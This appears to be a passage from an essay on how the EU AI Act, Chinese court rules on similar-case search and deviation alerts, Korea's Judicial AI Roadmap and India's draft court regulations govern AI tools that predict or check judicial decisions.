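The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and classifies AI systems mainly by the use their developers intend. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. They also include similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A program that shows a judge the probable outcome of a pending case would normally be high-risk.

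Purely administrative tools are not. The Act's recitals mention software that removes names from judgments or helps court staff to communicate.

A forecasting tool sold only to lawyers for advising clients also falls outside this category, because no judicial authority uses it. The same program could become high-risk if its developer offered it to a court. This division fits the objection that a forecast gives a judge no reason to decide a case a particular way, though it may well help a client. It also means the high-risk rules don't cover the lawyers and litigation funders who could keep a new kind of claim out of court.

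The Act makes an exception for some systems on the list that pose no significant risk. It can apply to software that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided the software is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that a court uses to check last year's judgments for inconsistency might qualify. Software that warns a judge who is still drafting fits the exception much less easily, because the judge has not completed the assessment. The exception never covers systems that profile people, so software that compares individual judges would remain high-risk. Its developer would have to meet extra duties under the Act, and France makes such comparisons a crime.

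The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Their data must also suit the setting where people will use the system. Developers of a system that forecasts pending cases should therefore not be able to rely on a test that uses the facts sections of finished judgments, which gave much higher scores in Strasbourg than summaries written before judgment did. The Act does not say this explicitly, so much depends on how regulators and standards bodies interpret "accuracy".

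The Act requires designers to take account of people's tendency to trust machines too much, which partly addresses entrenchment. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether judges decide differently after they start using a tool.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties on these court systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A court buying such a tool needs to check the date in the current version of the Act.

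### China's search for similar cases

Chinese courts have gone in the other direction and made comparison with past cases a duty. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court issued trial rules on searching for similar cases, which it defines as finished cases with similar basic facts, disputed issues and questions of law. Judges must search in four main situations:

- They plan to submit the case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the court's adjudication committee.
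- The law on the point is unclear, or courts have not settled on one rule.
- The court's president or a division head asks for a search.
- Some other reason makes a search necessary.

The result does not always bind the judge. A court must follow a "guiding case", one that the Supreme People's Court has formally selected, unless it conflicts with newer law or a later guiding case has replaced it. If a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why. Other similar cases are for reference only, and judges should look first at those from the past three years, which limits how long an old pattern of decisions can last.

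These rules address inconsistency in a way that a litigant can challenge. A judge who finds an earlier case can read it and explain why a detail such as a missing signature or a late payment makes the new case different.

An alert about a deviating judgment compares the result in a judge's draft with the results in cases the software classes as similar, and warns the judge if the gap is large. The warning may reveal a mistake, such as a prison term of 36 months where the judge meant 26, but it will also flag a judge who has noticed something that earlier courts missed.

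In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on the use of AI in courts. Under these opinions, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is only for reference, the judge remains responsible for the decision, and users may stop using it at any time. But the opinions also encourage warnings about deviating judgments, and list them among the tools for managing courts.

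The two parts are formally compatible, since an alert doesn't decide the case. But a judge's freedom to ignore an alert depends on who else can see it. If a division head receives it too, only a judge who departs from the pattern has to explain the decision to a superior. The 2022 rule protects the judge's formal authority but doesn't prevent existing patterns from becoming entrenched. The alerts are partly meant to entrench them, because their purpose is to make decisions more uniform.

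### Korea's roadmap

In December 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap that introduces AI in stages. The roadmap's tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing offenders' risk of reoffending (Choi and Oh, 2026, *Governing adjudication with AI*).

Choi and Oh reviewed Korean research on judgment prediction and found that the engineers who build models hardly deal with the lawyers who write about whether courts should use them. No study they reviewed has both an engineer and a lawyer among its authors, and none of the legal work evaluates a Korean model. Korean courts have therefore committed to a plan before anyone has tested a Korean system against the legal objections.

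One recommendation is to split criminal prediction into three tasks: whether the defendant is guilty, which provision applies, and what the sentence should be. A combined score could hide the lack of acquittals in benchmarks such as CAIL2018, but separate tasks would expose it.

They also want courts to begin with simple, interpretable models and with methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model relies on the wrong things, as some of the Strasbourg models did, but a court that finds such a problem must still decide what to do about it.

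According to Choi and Oh, the roadmap lists the tasks, while the safeguards are their own proposal. They would treat judicial independence, the duty to give reasons and the principle that punishment must match guilt as design requirements. Developers might otherwise add them only at the end.

### India's draft regulations

India's Supreme Court has proposed forbidding one of the uses that Korea plans. On 3 June 2026, its AI committee published draft regulations for consultation. Indian courts then had a backlog of more than 56 million cases. The blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) quotes the draft as keeping AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority".

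The draft would prohibit courts, without exception, from using AI to decide cases or pass sentence. It would also prohibit them, again without exception, from using AI to score the risk of reoffending, a defendant's suitability for bail or a witness's credibility. It would allow them to use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and checking documents.

These rules protect judges' independence more firmly than the Chinese ones because no official could relax them. They are less clear about the programs Indian researchers have been building. Malik and colleagues hoped that a model could reduce the backlog by suggesting outcomes to judges. Such a suggestion predicts the court's conduct, not the litigant's, and a developer could present it as legal research. A judge with hundreds of files waiting may adopt the suggestion without much thought and issue it under their own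 name.

The draft regulates courts, so a lawyer in Delhi could still use forecasts to choose clients. It would also do little to reduce inconsistency between judges. rawveg fairly presents the proposal as a refusal to let the backlog determine how courts decide, but people who have waited ten years for a hearing would still need more judges or a faster procedure.
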